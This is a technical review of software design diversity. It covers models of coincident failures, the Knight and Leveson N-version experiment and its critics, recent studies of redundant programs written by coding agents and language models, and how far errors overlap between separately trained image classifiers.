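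Eckhardt and Lee worked through a milder case, in which about 99 percent of inputs cause no program to fail and even the hardest inputs make only one program in ten fail. The average program fails on about one input in 5,000. Because some inputs are harder than others, a majority vote needs 17 programs to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, rather than the five that would be enough if programs failed independently.

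Voting can also do harm, because on an input where more than half of all possible modules would fail, each extra voter makes a wrong majority more likely. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a few such inputs keep the failure rate of the vote above five in a million however many programs take part. In another, the system is most reliable with seven programs, and adding more makes it worse. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty is distributed in real software, so these examples show only what can happen.

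### Two different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's two teams work separately, but the same difficulty function applies to both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the teams have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, $\theta_A$ or $\theta_B$. On a given input $x$, a module from each method fails with probability $\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x)$. Averaging over inputs gives

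$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A \theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When the two methods are the same, the covariance is the variance of $\theta$, and the formula becomes Eckhardt and Lee's. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two modules can in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

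In the example, suppose that method B also has a difficulty of 0.3 on one input in 1,000, but that none of these inputs are hard for method A. The two modules then fail together at a rate of

$$2 \times (0.001 \times 0.3 \times 0.0001) + 0.998 \times 0.0001^2 \approx 0.00000007,$$

or about one in 14 million. This is less than half the rate that independence predicts. A failure by module A now suggests that the input is one that method B handles well.

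This result depends on there being almost no overlap between the two sets of hard inputs.

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both modules fail together |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 11,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 110,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 6 million (as independence predicts) |
| None | 1 in 14 million |

For their modules to fail together less often than independent modules would, the two methods must share fewer than one in 1,000 of their hard inputs, which is fewer than they would share by chance. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no way to justify assuming this for a real system. But the table shows that a second method can be well worth having even when the methods share more. At an overlap of 10 percent, the modules are far from independent, yet they fail together only a tenth as often as two modules built by one method.

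Failures can be negatively correlated when the methods have different difficulty functions, but they don't have to be. In the rows for 50, 10 and 1 percent, the difficulty functions differ and the correlation is still positive. People sometimes overstate this result. For example, *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023), which applies the model to image classifiers, says that failures will be negatively correlated if the methods have different difficulty functions.

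What does hold in general follows from the fact that a square is never negative. Since $E[(\theta_A - \theta_B)^2] \ge 0$,

$$E[\theta_A \theta_B] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E[\theta_A^2] + E[\theta_B^2]\right).$$

The chance that both modules in a mixed pair fail is therefore no higher than the average of the chances for a pair from method A and a pair from method B. If engineers have no reason to prefer one same-method pair to the other, they should build the mixed pair. Littlewood illustrated this with invented data on two types of hardware component. The estimated chance that both components fail was 9.1 percent for two of type A, 7.6 percent for two of type B and 6.6 percent for one of each. If the two types had failed independently, the chance for the mixed pair would have been 2.9 percent, so mixing the types helped even though their failures were still positively correlated.

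The rule can mislead if one method is much worse than the other. In the main example, a module from method A fails on 30 percent of A's hard inputs. If a module from method B fails on 40 percent of those inputs, a second module from method A is the better backup, however different B's other failures are.

It also doesn't carry over to majority votes, for which Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule. Suppose three kinds of input each occur once in 1,000. Modules from method A always fail on kinds 1 and 2, those from B on kinds 2 and 3, and those from C on kinds 1 and 3, so each module fails on two inputs in 1,000. A vote with one module from each method fails on all three kinds, because two of the three modules are wrong each time, while a vote with three modules from method A fails only on kinds 1 and 2.

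### From error rates and correlation to shared failures

These formulas give averages over all the modules that a method might produce. A tester who has two particular modules can instead measure their failure rates, $p_A$ and $p_B$, and their error correlation, $\rho$. To calculate the correlation, the tester records each module's result on each input as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The covariance of the two records is $P(\text{both fail}) - p_A p_B$, the same quantity that Butler and Finelli said testers would have to measure directly. The correlation is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are $\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)}$ and $\sqrt{p_B(1-p_B)}$. Rearranging gives

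$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A p_B + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}.$$

When failures are rare, even a weak positive correlation between two modules adds far more to their joint failure rate than the product of their individual failure rates does. The results below are for two modules that each fail on one input in 1,000.

| Error correlation | Both modules fail together |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
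| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

In most fields a correlation of 0.1 would count as negligible. Here it makes shared failures about 100 times as common as independence predicts.

The failure rates also limit how much the failures can overlap:

$$\max(0,\; p_A + p_B - 1) \;\le\; P(\text{both fail}) \;\le\; \min(p_A, p_B).$$

Two modules cannot fail together more often than the better one fails, which sets the upper limit. They reach it when the other module fails every time the better one does. The lower limit is the least they can fail together, which is zero for reliable modules. Modules whose failure rates add up to more than 100 percent must sometimes fail together. If two modules fail on 60 and 70 percent of a very hard set of questions, they must both fail on at least 30 percent of it, and can both fail on at most 60 percent.

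These limits make correlations hard to compare. If one module fails on one input in 100 and another on one in 1,000, their correlation cannot exceed about 0.31. At that seemingly moderate value, the worse module fails on every input where the better one does, so it gives no protection as a backup. Reliable modules also cannot have strongly negative correlations. If two modules each fail on one input in 1,000, their correlation cannot be lower than about −0.001. With more than two modules, even the full set of pairwise correlations does not determine how often all of them fail together.

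### What the models assume

Littlewood points out that builders of redundant software used to conflate several meanings of "independent". Development is independent if the teams do not influence each other. In the models, this makes the modules' failures independent on any given input. But when a system is in use, nobody knows in advance which input will come next, and one module's failure is evidence that the input is hard, so the other modules are more likely to fail on it too. Independent development therefore does not make failures independent on an unknown input.

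Eckhardt and Lee thus assumed ideal conditions and still got more shared failures than independence predicts. Real teams are less isolated. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When Does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, note that developers often have similar educations, use the same reference books and receive the same corrections to the specification. Two image classifiers that learn from the same mislabelled photographs have a similar problem. Allowing for such influences adds a term to the formula:

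$$P(\text{both fail}) = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta) + E[C(x)],$$

where $C(x)$ is the covariance between the two modules' failures on the particular input $x$. It is positive when a shared influence leads both teams into the same mistake.

Contact between teams can also help. If a manager corrects a specification error for both teams, each module becomes more reliable, which may outweigh any new misunderstanding that the correction spreads. Boeing decided against separately written versions of the application software for its 777 airliner because keeping the teams apart would have hindered communication among the engineers. Salako and Strigini object that the choice need not be all or nothing. They also show that a project can sometimes gain by deliberately making $C(x)$ negative, so that where one module is weak the other tends to be strong.

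Testing can link modules that started out independent, as Popov and Littlewood (2004) point out in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*. Suppose engineers repair every fault their tests reveal, and a certain kind of input occurs once in 100,000. If both modules go through the same 100,000 random tests, there is a 37 percent chance, as calculated earlier, that the tests miss this kind of input and neither module is repaired for it. If each module gets a separate set of tests, the chance that neither is repaired falls to 14 percent. Running both sets on both modules gives the same 14 percent and also makes each module more reliable.

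The models' predictions also depend on the operational distribution staying the same. If the hard inputs in the main example become ten times as common, the pair fails together about once in 1,100 inputs instead of once in 11,000. An attacker who can recognise hard inputs and sends only those will make both modules fail together 9 percent of the time.

A given pair of modules may be much better or worse than the average pair. Suppose the hard inputs in the example are all one recurring situation, and each module either always fails in it or always handles it. In 9 percent of pairs, both modules always fail there, so the pair fails about once in 1,000 inputs. In the other 91 percent, at least one module handles the situation, and shared failures are extremely rare. Hardly any pair fails at close to the average rate of one in 11,000 inputs. If the hard inputs are instead many unrelated situations,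 most pairs will be close to the average.

Shared failures still need to be measured when the modules use different sensors. In a nuclear reactor's protection system, for instance, one channel might trigger a shutdown based on temperature and the other based on pressure. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, recommend such designs but argue that the channels' failures will probably still be positively correlated. An emergency that is hard to recognise from temperature may also be hard to recognise from pressure.

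How much this matters for a real system depends on how much difficulty varies across inputs. Some evidence suggests that it varies greatly for language models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on question templates in which only one value changed, and found that a few values caused a large share of the failures. The concentration was stronger among failures that persisted across repeated answers. However, each model could have its own set of troublesome values, and modules will fail together more often than chance only if the same inputs are hard for many of them.

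Measuring the difficulty of an input requires many modules built for the same task, because difficulty is the share of modules that fail on that input. For most of the theory's history, commissioning that many programs was too expensive outside small experiments, but language models can now write them cheaply. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write programs to three specifications, requesting 100 programs for each combination of settings.

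## Do separately written programs fail on the same inputs?

Engineers were using redundant programs long before language models made them easy to produce. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification, and a component called a voter compares the results (N is the number of versions). Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA and one of the method's inventors, conjectured that teams working independently would seldom make errors that made their programs fail at the same time. Some supporters argued that each version would then need less testing, and one suggested ordering versions by mail from hobbyist programmers. By the mid-1980s, a pair of separately written programs controlled the wing slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. Another pair controlled railway signals around Gothenburg in Sweden, and the signals turned red if the two programs' outputs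 differed.

The more optimistic claims assumed that versions fail independently, or nearly so. Earlier experiments had found some shared mistakes, but none could properly test the assumption.

### A million tests of 27 programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program reads up to 100 simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. It checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the results using rules supplied with the input. The output is 241 yes-or-no values, one of which is the launch decision.

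The students worked alone, in Pascal, and had instructions not to discuss the project with each other. They reported spending about 48 hours on average. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. The 27 programs then processed the same million random inputs, and the researchers compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 values was wrong.

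Each input stood for an unusual radar event. At one event every ten minutes, a million would take about 20 years.

Taken one at a time, the programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1 percent of the inputs. The average was about 700 failures in a million. If $p_i$ is the failure rate of program $i$ and the programs fail independently, the probability that two or more fail on the same input is

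$$1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1-p_j).$$

The first product is the probability that no program fails, and the sum is the probability that exactly one does. With the measured failure rates, the formula predicts about 126 joint failures in a million inputs, but Knight and Leveson counted 1,255. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

The gap between expected and observed joint failures is much wider for larger groups of programs. Calculating from the published failure counts, if the programs failed independently, we would expect three or more to fail together on fewer than one of the million inputs. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, including two on which eight of the 27 programs failed.

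Programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs, so a shared university doesn't explain the result. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from California, failed on every one of them. If their failures were independent, the two programs would share about 0.3 failures on average. Program 20 was correct on 99.9 percent of all inputs, but it would have been useless as a backup for program 8.

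### The mistakes behind the joint failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults (errors in the program text), about half of which occurred in two or more programs. The faults that occurred in only one program were often slips. One student, for instance, passed a function the vertical position of the wrong point, which made the program fail on 1,297 inputs.

The shared faults were more subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers with limited precision, and the cosine hardly changes when an angle is close to zero. The cosines of 0.01 and 0.02 degrees agree to six decimal places, so a program can treat two angles as equal when one is twice as large as the other.

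More than one student also checked incorrectly whether three points lie on a line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if that point is at an end and 180 degrees if it is between the other two. These students forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake made one of their programs fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and all 37 were among the 231.

Programs can share a mistake but rarely fail together because of it. The cosine mistake made each of the four programs that had it fail on between 71 and 206 inputs, but two or more failed together because of it on only eight inputs. Many of the faults behind the joint failures, however, had no obvious connection, and some were in entirely different parts of the programs. Knight and Leveson eventually realized that the connection was in what the programs had to compute for a particular input. The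 difficulty function describes the same thing, since an input can be hard for many programmers even if each gets it wrong in a different way.

The specification doesn't seem to have caused the shared failures. Another group had run into ambiguities in an earlier version, and Knight and Leveson removed them before their own experiment. They suggested instead that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, or that programmers may make all sorts of mistakes but find the unusual ones more easily when they test.

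### The critics

Most of the criticism came from Avizienis and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting the experiment.

The critics mainly complained that the experiment had not followed the proper N-version method, with its strict rules for isolating teams and documenting their communication. Avizienis wrote of a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the published definition and isolated the programmers in the same way as UCLA did. UCLA's programmers were also students. A stricter process might still have reduced joint failures, but nobody had tested this by comparing two processes on the same problem.

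The critics also considered 200 tests far too few, but these tests only decided which programs entered the experiment, and the students had already tested their own programs. The programs' average failure rate was 0.0007, lower than in comparable studies. The rate was 0.006 in a NASA experiment and 0.27 in one of Kelly's, although Kelly's test inputs may have been unusually hard. More testing would have removed some faults, but not necessarily the shared ones. In a separate study of eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

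Avizienis and Lyu pointed to a UCLA experiment that seemed to contradict the result. Six teams had written a flight-control program in six languages, and the 82 faults they removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson objected that this counts faults, whereas a voter is affected by failures. Their own data support the objection, because unrelated faults caused many of the joint failures in their experiment. The UCLA papers didn't report how often the programs failed together, so they couldn't show that the failures were independent. After acceptance, the UCLA researchers found 11 more faults, two of them identical. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that shared faults are more likely to survive testing.

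Another objection was that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, since its specification was six pages long and UCLA's was 64. Knight and Leveson answered that UCLA's specification was long because it dictated algorithms, variables and data structures, which leaves programmers less room to differ. Both programs were small by industrial standards, and it remained an open question whether the result holds for large ones.

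Joseph's objection to the definition of failure is stronger. Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most of the versions were wrong. Joseph argued that the system gives a wrong result only if the wrong versions agree. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed, which is true of an aircraft in flight. But the railway signals in Gothenburg could safely turn red, and for such a system it matters greatly whether two wrong programs give the same wrong answer.

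The best evidence against the critics came from the NASA experiment. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions of another program, using a method close to UCLA's, and the researchers ran them on 921,000 inputs. The versions again failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Kelly was one of the researchers who reported this result.

Joseph also wanted evidence from real systems, such as the Airbus A320. According to *Reasoning about the Reliability*, the Airbus fleets have since flown for a very long time on diverse flight-control software, apparently without a critical failure. This record doesn't show that the versions fail independently. Each version may be very reliable, or the rare inputs that make several versions fail may not have occurred.

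Knight and Leveson claimed only that separately written programs did not fail independently on the one problem they studied, and none of the objections refutes that. They advised against relying on N-version programming in critical systems if the reliability calculation assumes independent failures.

### Is voting still worth its cost?

A vote can be useful even if the programs are far from independent. Hatton (1997) argued in *N-version design versus one good version* that several ordinary versions are more reliable than one good version and cost less in the long run, especially where failures are expensive.

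The 1986 programs give this argument some support. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) calculates that one program failed on average on 698 inputs in a million and a majority vote of three on 37, which makes the vote 19 times as reliable. The individual failure rates imply that it would have been about 640 times as reliable if the programs had failed independently. The vote fell far short of that, but a factor of 19 is still large. If three times the budget would make a single program only five times as reliable, it would be better to spend the money on three programs and a vote.

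Much of the factor of 19 comes from one bad program. The worst of the 27 programs accounts for about half of all the failures, and two better programs usually outvote it when it fails. Without this program, the average vote is only 11 times as reliable as the average single program. A buyer who could identify and reject the bad program would therefore gain less from voting than one who couldn't.

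Littlewood and colleagues disputed Hatton's further claim that voting becomes more worthwhile as programs improve. They imitated better programming by removing the worst of the 1986 programs one after another. The advantage of the vote first fell from 19 to 7, then rose unevenly, reaching 47 with nine programs removed, which supports Hatton. The researchers had tested the NASA programs under six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures, which made the programs more or less reliable. Contrary to Hatton's claim, voting helped these programs less when they were more reliable.

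| One program: failures per million inputs | Vote of three: failures per million inputs | Advantage of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 18 | 2 times |
| 73 | 17 | 4 times |
| 83 | 17 | 5 times |
| 472 | 140 | 3 times |
| 6,387 | 100 | 64 times |
| 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 times |

Voting helped most when the programs were bad, and by at most a factor of five when they were good. Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. Their models allow voting to help more with either good or bad programs, so nobody can assume in advance that it will be worthwhile.

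In a larger study, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, van der Meulen (2008) analysed more than 60 problems from a programming contest website, drawing on 2.5 million programs submitted by people around the world. Among reliable programs, using a pair instead of a single program reduced the probability of an undetected failure about 100-fold on average. Unreliable programs failed almost independently, but the dependence increased as the programs improved.

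Part of this trend arises because two programs can't fail together more often than either one fails. If each fails on half of its inputs, they can fail together at most twice as often as independence predicts. If each fails on one input in 1,000, the limit rises to 1,000 times as often.

The contest programs were short and their authors were mostly students, but they show how common a single mistake can be. In one problem, the input included two numbers marking the ends of a range. About 26 percent of the programs van der Meulen examined for this problem gave the answer 0 when the larger number came first.

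None of these studies measured how reliable a single program would have been if a team had spent the same money on it alone. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) describes a 2001 analysis by the computer scientist Lui Sha, who concluded that with a fixed budget one carefully developed version is almost always better than three voted ones. Sha and Hatton disagree largely about how fast a program improves as developers spend more on it. Splitting the budget among three programs is better if a third of it buys most of the reliability that the whole would, but worse if reliability keeps rising steeply with spending.

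### The same test with coding agents

Coding agents, which are language models with tools that let them write, run and correct programs, remove much of the work of writing extra versions. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of the students. Working from the original specification, 23 models, running in five agent systems, each attempted the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Twelve attempts produced no usable program, five programs crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer in the 200 acceptance tests. The remaining 48 programs ran on a million random inputs.

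More than half of them, 27 programs, never failed. Even so, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas independence predicts 115.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if independent | 126 | 115 |
| Average failures of one program, per million inputs | 698 | 387 |
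| Average failures of a vote of three, per million inputs | 37 | 131 |
| The same, if independent (calculated) | 1.1 | 0.3 |

Joint failures were 10 times as common in 1986 as expected if the programs failed independently, and 3.7 times as common in 2026. The lower ratio doesn't show that the agents' programs are more independent, because the expected number of joint failures rises with the number of programs, while a shared flaw affects the same inputs however many programs have it. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, there were 419 joint failures, 155 times the 2.7 expected under independence.

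The effect on voting is easier to compare. The average agent program was more reliable than the average student program, but a vote of three agent programs failed more often than a vote of three student ones. Voting made the student programs 19 times as reliable and the agent programs only three times as reliable. The comparison is rough because Ron and colleagues drew their inputs uniformly at random, while the 1986 inputs followed an estimate of real use. It is still a second case in which the more reliable programs gained less from voting.

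### One geometric mistake

Most of the agents' joint failures come from a mistake about circles. Three of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and the mistake turned up in two of them. The correct method finds the minimum enclosing circle, the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many of the programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same unless the triangle has an angle above 90 degrees, in which case the circumcircle is larger, sometimes much larger. If two points are 10 units apart and the third is one unit to the side of their midpoint, a circle of radius 5 contains them all, but the circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the input specifies a radius of 8, a program with this mistake reports that the points don't fit.

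The mistake occurred in all three languages and in several agent systems. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs of the 21 programs with failures, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues report that voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and take this as strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful. A calculation shows where the remaining failures come from. Suppose that 18 of the 48 programs share a flaw that makes them fail on the same 419 inputs. A vote of three fails on those inputs if at least two of the three programs have the flaw. The number of such triples is

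$$\binom{18}{2} \times 30 + \binom{18}{3} = 4{,}590 + 816 = 5{,}406,$$

or 31 percent of the 17,296 possible triples. If each of these fails 419 times and the others never fail, the average is 131.

The flaw explains all but 10 of the 429 joint failures. If two of the other programs share those 10, they add 46 triples that fail 10 times each. The average then becomes 130.99 and the number of triples that never fail becomes 11,844, exactly the figures that Ron and colleagues report. Almost every failure that remains after the vote therefore comes from the one shared flaw.

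| Source of failures (calculated) | One program | Vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| The shared flaw | 157 | 131 |
| Everything else | 230 | less than 0.1 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed nearly all the failures unique to one program, but only a sixth of those caused by the shared flaw. More than 90 percent of the failures in the second row came from a single program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. As in 1986, much of the benefit of voting came from protecting against one bad program. If more than half of the agents had made the circle mistake, voting would have made the resulting failures more frequent.

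The results were also split in a way the average doesn't show. A program picked at random from the 48 had a 56 percent chance of never failing, and a vote among three picked at random had a 68 percent chance. None of the 11 programs from the Codex system that passed the acceptance tests ever failed, so someone who knew to pick one of them would not have needed a vote.

It would have been fairly easy to expose the circle mistake with more tests. It affects 419 inputs in a million, so 200 tests have only an 8 percent chance of catching it, but about 7,000 have a 95 percent chance. The testers would not need to know the right answers in advance, because 18 programs disagree with the other 30 on those inputs, and a person could then work out which group is right. That may be a better use of the 48 programs than having them vote. Ron and colleagues similarly suggest using shared failures to find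 ambiguous parts of a specification.

They trace most of the joint failures to places where the specification is weak. This explanation is plausible for a smaller group of failures, in which programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro handled an angle near 180 degrees in a way that matters only when precision is limited. Four students did much the same with cosines. The explanation is less convincing for the failures involving circles, because whether three points fit inside a circle has one correct answer, and the programs got the geometry wrong.

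The experiment covers one problem, and each combination of model, agent system and language had only one attempt. The problem has been public since 1986, so the models' training data may have included solutions to it, including wrong ones.

### Two hundred and twenty-four problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues covered many more problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026). They had 12 language models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, using three kinds of instruction and taking five samples for each combination, for a total of about 200,000 programs. They chose problems of medium difficulty because programs that all succeed or all fail reveal little about independence. They first screened the programs with three basic tests, and 41 percent failed the screening.

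The researchers scored voting by dividing the improvement it achieved by the improvement it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. For example, if a single program is fully correct 80 percent of the time, voting raises that to 85 percent, and independent failures would have raised it to 90 percent, the score is 0.5. Votes of three programs scored 0.43 and votes of five scored 0.44, so voting achieved less than half the improvement expected from independent failures, and adding two programs made little difference.

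Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. The 0.88 is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that only 68 percent of the programs that passed the entrance check also passed all the other tests, so the absolute levels call for some caution.

The score was 0.27 when all three programs in the vote came from the same model and 0.44 when they came from at least two models. Using more than one programming language helped less, and rewording the instructions had hardly any effect. This suggests choosing models that complement each other, though even the mixed votes were far from independent.

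The result most relevant to corner cases comes from Nogueira and colleagues, who compared ordinary tests with edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a problem allows, such as the largest permitted size. They scored each pair of programs by how many standard deviations their shared failures were above the number expected by chance. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. They conclude that failures coincide more under difficult conditions.

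The rise is smaller than it looks, because the score also depends on the number of tests. Let $T$ be the number of tests and $\rho$ the error correlation. The definition of the score then simplifies to

$$Z = \rho\sqrt{T-1}.$$

Two programs that fail on exactly the same tests score 3 if there are ten tests and about 4.5 if there are 21. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and an average of 20.6 edge cases, so the scores correspond to these correlations:

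$$\frac{2.04}{\sqrt{9}} \approx 0.68 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{3.39}{\sqrt{19.6}} \approx 0.77.$$

The conversion is approximate, because the scores are averages over many pairs and the number of edge cases varied from problem to problem. It is also uncertain whether the correlation is higher on edge cases than on ordinary tests. If the three entrance tests were taken from the ten ordinary ones, only seven were left, and the correlation on ordinary tests would be about 0.83, which is higher than on edge cases. In these data, the overlap is strong on both kinds of test, but the evidence that it is stronger on edge cases is weak.

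These correlations also cover only pairs in which both programs failed at least one test, because the correlation is undefined for a program that never fails. They therefore don't estimate the error correlation of two randomly chosen programs.

The researchers then read about 650 faulty programs from 15 of the problems. In one problem, many programs repeated a calculation step by step where a direct formula exists, and they all ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models produced 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models produced none. In another problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had made the same mistake of considering overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, instead of how its contents were arranged. Programs like these can look more different on a few tests than they are, and they might all fail on other inputs.

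No combination of models was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, scored 0.98 on its own, and the best pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97. Most of the 12 models were small or old even when the study appeared, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest models now in use. The comparison also favours the single model somewhat, because the researchers knew from the tests which one was best. When failures are too rare for testing to rank the models, a developer has to choose without knowing which is best, and a vote among several models limits the damage from a bad choice.

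## Do separately trained image classifiers fail on the same images?

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "stop sign", to an image. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of internal numbers. Training starts with random values for these numbers and adjusts them until the network labels a large set of example images well. Engineers can get another version by training again from different random values, which costs much less than hiring another team of programmers, but the two versions will probably share most of their mistakes.

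### What a new random start leaves unchanged

Two networks trained in this way learn from the same images and labels, including the wrong labels, and neither gets examples of situations missing from the images. They also have the same training objective, which rewards a correct label regardless of how the network produces it. If nearly all the snowploughs in the training images are on snowy roads, the snow predicts the label almost as well as the vehicle does. Researchers call a clue like this a shortcut. Both networks are likely to learn it, and both may then fail on a snowplough parked where there is no snow.

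Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, measured how much a classifier's errors change when it is trained again from a different random start. They trained ResNet-50, a common network design, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Two copies trained this way each labelled about 76 percent of the test images correctly. Exactly one of the two was right on 8.5 percent of the images, compared with the 36 percent expected if their failures were independent. Each copy therefore failed on more than 80 percent of the images that the other got wrong.

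### Digits and traffic signs

Changing the learning method reduces the overlap in errors, but often not by enough to make voting worthwhile. *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* (Machida, 2019) compared a neural network with two older kinds of classifier, a random forest and a support vector machine. All three learned from the same 60,000 handwritten digits and labelled 10,000 others. The network made 109 errors, the random forest 293 and the support vector machine 296.

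All three were wrong on 66 digits. If they had failed independently, the expected number would have been about 0.1.

A majority vote did worse than the network alone. The other two classifiers corrected the network on the 20 digits that only it got wrong, but they outvoted it on the 104 digits that only it got right. The vote therefore failed on 109 − 20 + 104 = 193 digits. (Like Knight and Leveson, Machida counted a vote as failed whenever most of the modules were wrong.)

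Machida also compared three neural network designs and repeated both comparisons on photographs of Belgian traffic signs. The published counts are enough to calculate how a vote would have done in each comparison.

| Test | Errors of the best classifier | All three wrong | Errors of a vote | Errors of a vote, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 digits, three learning methods | 109 | 66 | 193 | 15 |
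| 10,000 digits, three network designs | 89 | 29 | 90 | 4 |
| 2,520 signs, three learning methods | 130 | 86 | 230 | 73 |
| 2,520 signs, three network designs | 130 | 64 | 149 | 35 |

The vote never beat the best of the three classifiers, but it always beat their average. As with the programs written by language models, voting mainly helps a developer who doesn't know which module is best.

Machida suggests using disagreement as an alarm instead. An alarm on every disagreement among the three learning methods would have caught at least 43 of the network's 109 errors on digits, but it would also have gone off on 330 digits that the network had labelled correctly. That many false alarms may be acceptable if a person can check the flagged cases, but not if every alarm makes a car brake.

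These classifiers all learned from the same training images, but Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...?*, trained theirs on separate data. They wanted to know whether redundancy could make it affordable to test a driverless car's vision. They estimated that directly testing whether it was safer than a human driver would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled video frames. Labelling them would cost about 1.2 trillion euros, a third of Germany's annual output.

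The experiments used small, simple images rather than road scenes. Even the networks that differed most, in training data, design and random starting weights, had an error correlation close to 0.60. At that correlation, two modules that each fail on one input in 1,000 would fail together on about one input in 1,700, though the correlation could well be different at such low failure rates.

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train the networks to fail independently by penalising them for correlated errors. This brought the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different views of the same object worked better, but still not well enough to achieve the reduction in testing that independent failures would allow.

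In 2024, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues put three object detectors in a simulated car and damaged some of them by changing their internal numbers at random (*Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*). Voting among the three detectors could tolerate damage to one. This is good evidence that voting protects against damage to a single module, such as a memory fault, but it is little evidence about corner cases, because all three detectors were versions of the same model, YOLOv5, and received the same camera images.

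### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Two accurate classifiers agree on most images simply because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore used a measure called error consistency, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the two failure rates. If the failures are independent, both classifiers are right or both are wrong on a share of images equal to

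$$c_{\text{exp}} = (1-p_A)(1-p_B) + p_A\,p_B.$$

If the observed share is $c_{\text{obs}}$, the error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that the classifiers fail on exactly the same images.

Suppose that two classifiers are each right on 900 of 1,000 images. Both are right on 860 and both are wrong on 60, so they agree on 92 percent. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. The error consistency is

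$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.56.$$

When the failure rates are equal, as they are here, $\kappa$ equals the error correlation. It does not depend on whether two wrong labels match.

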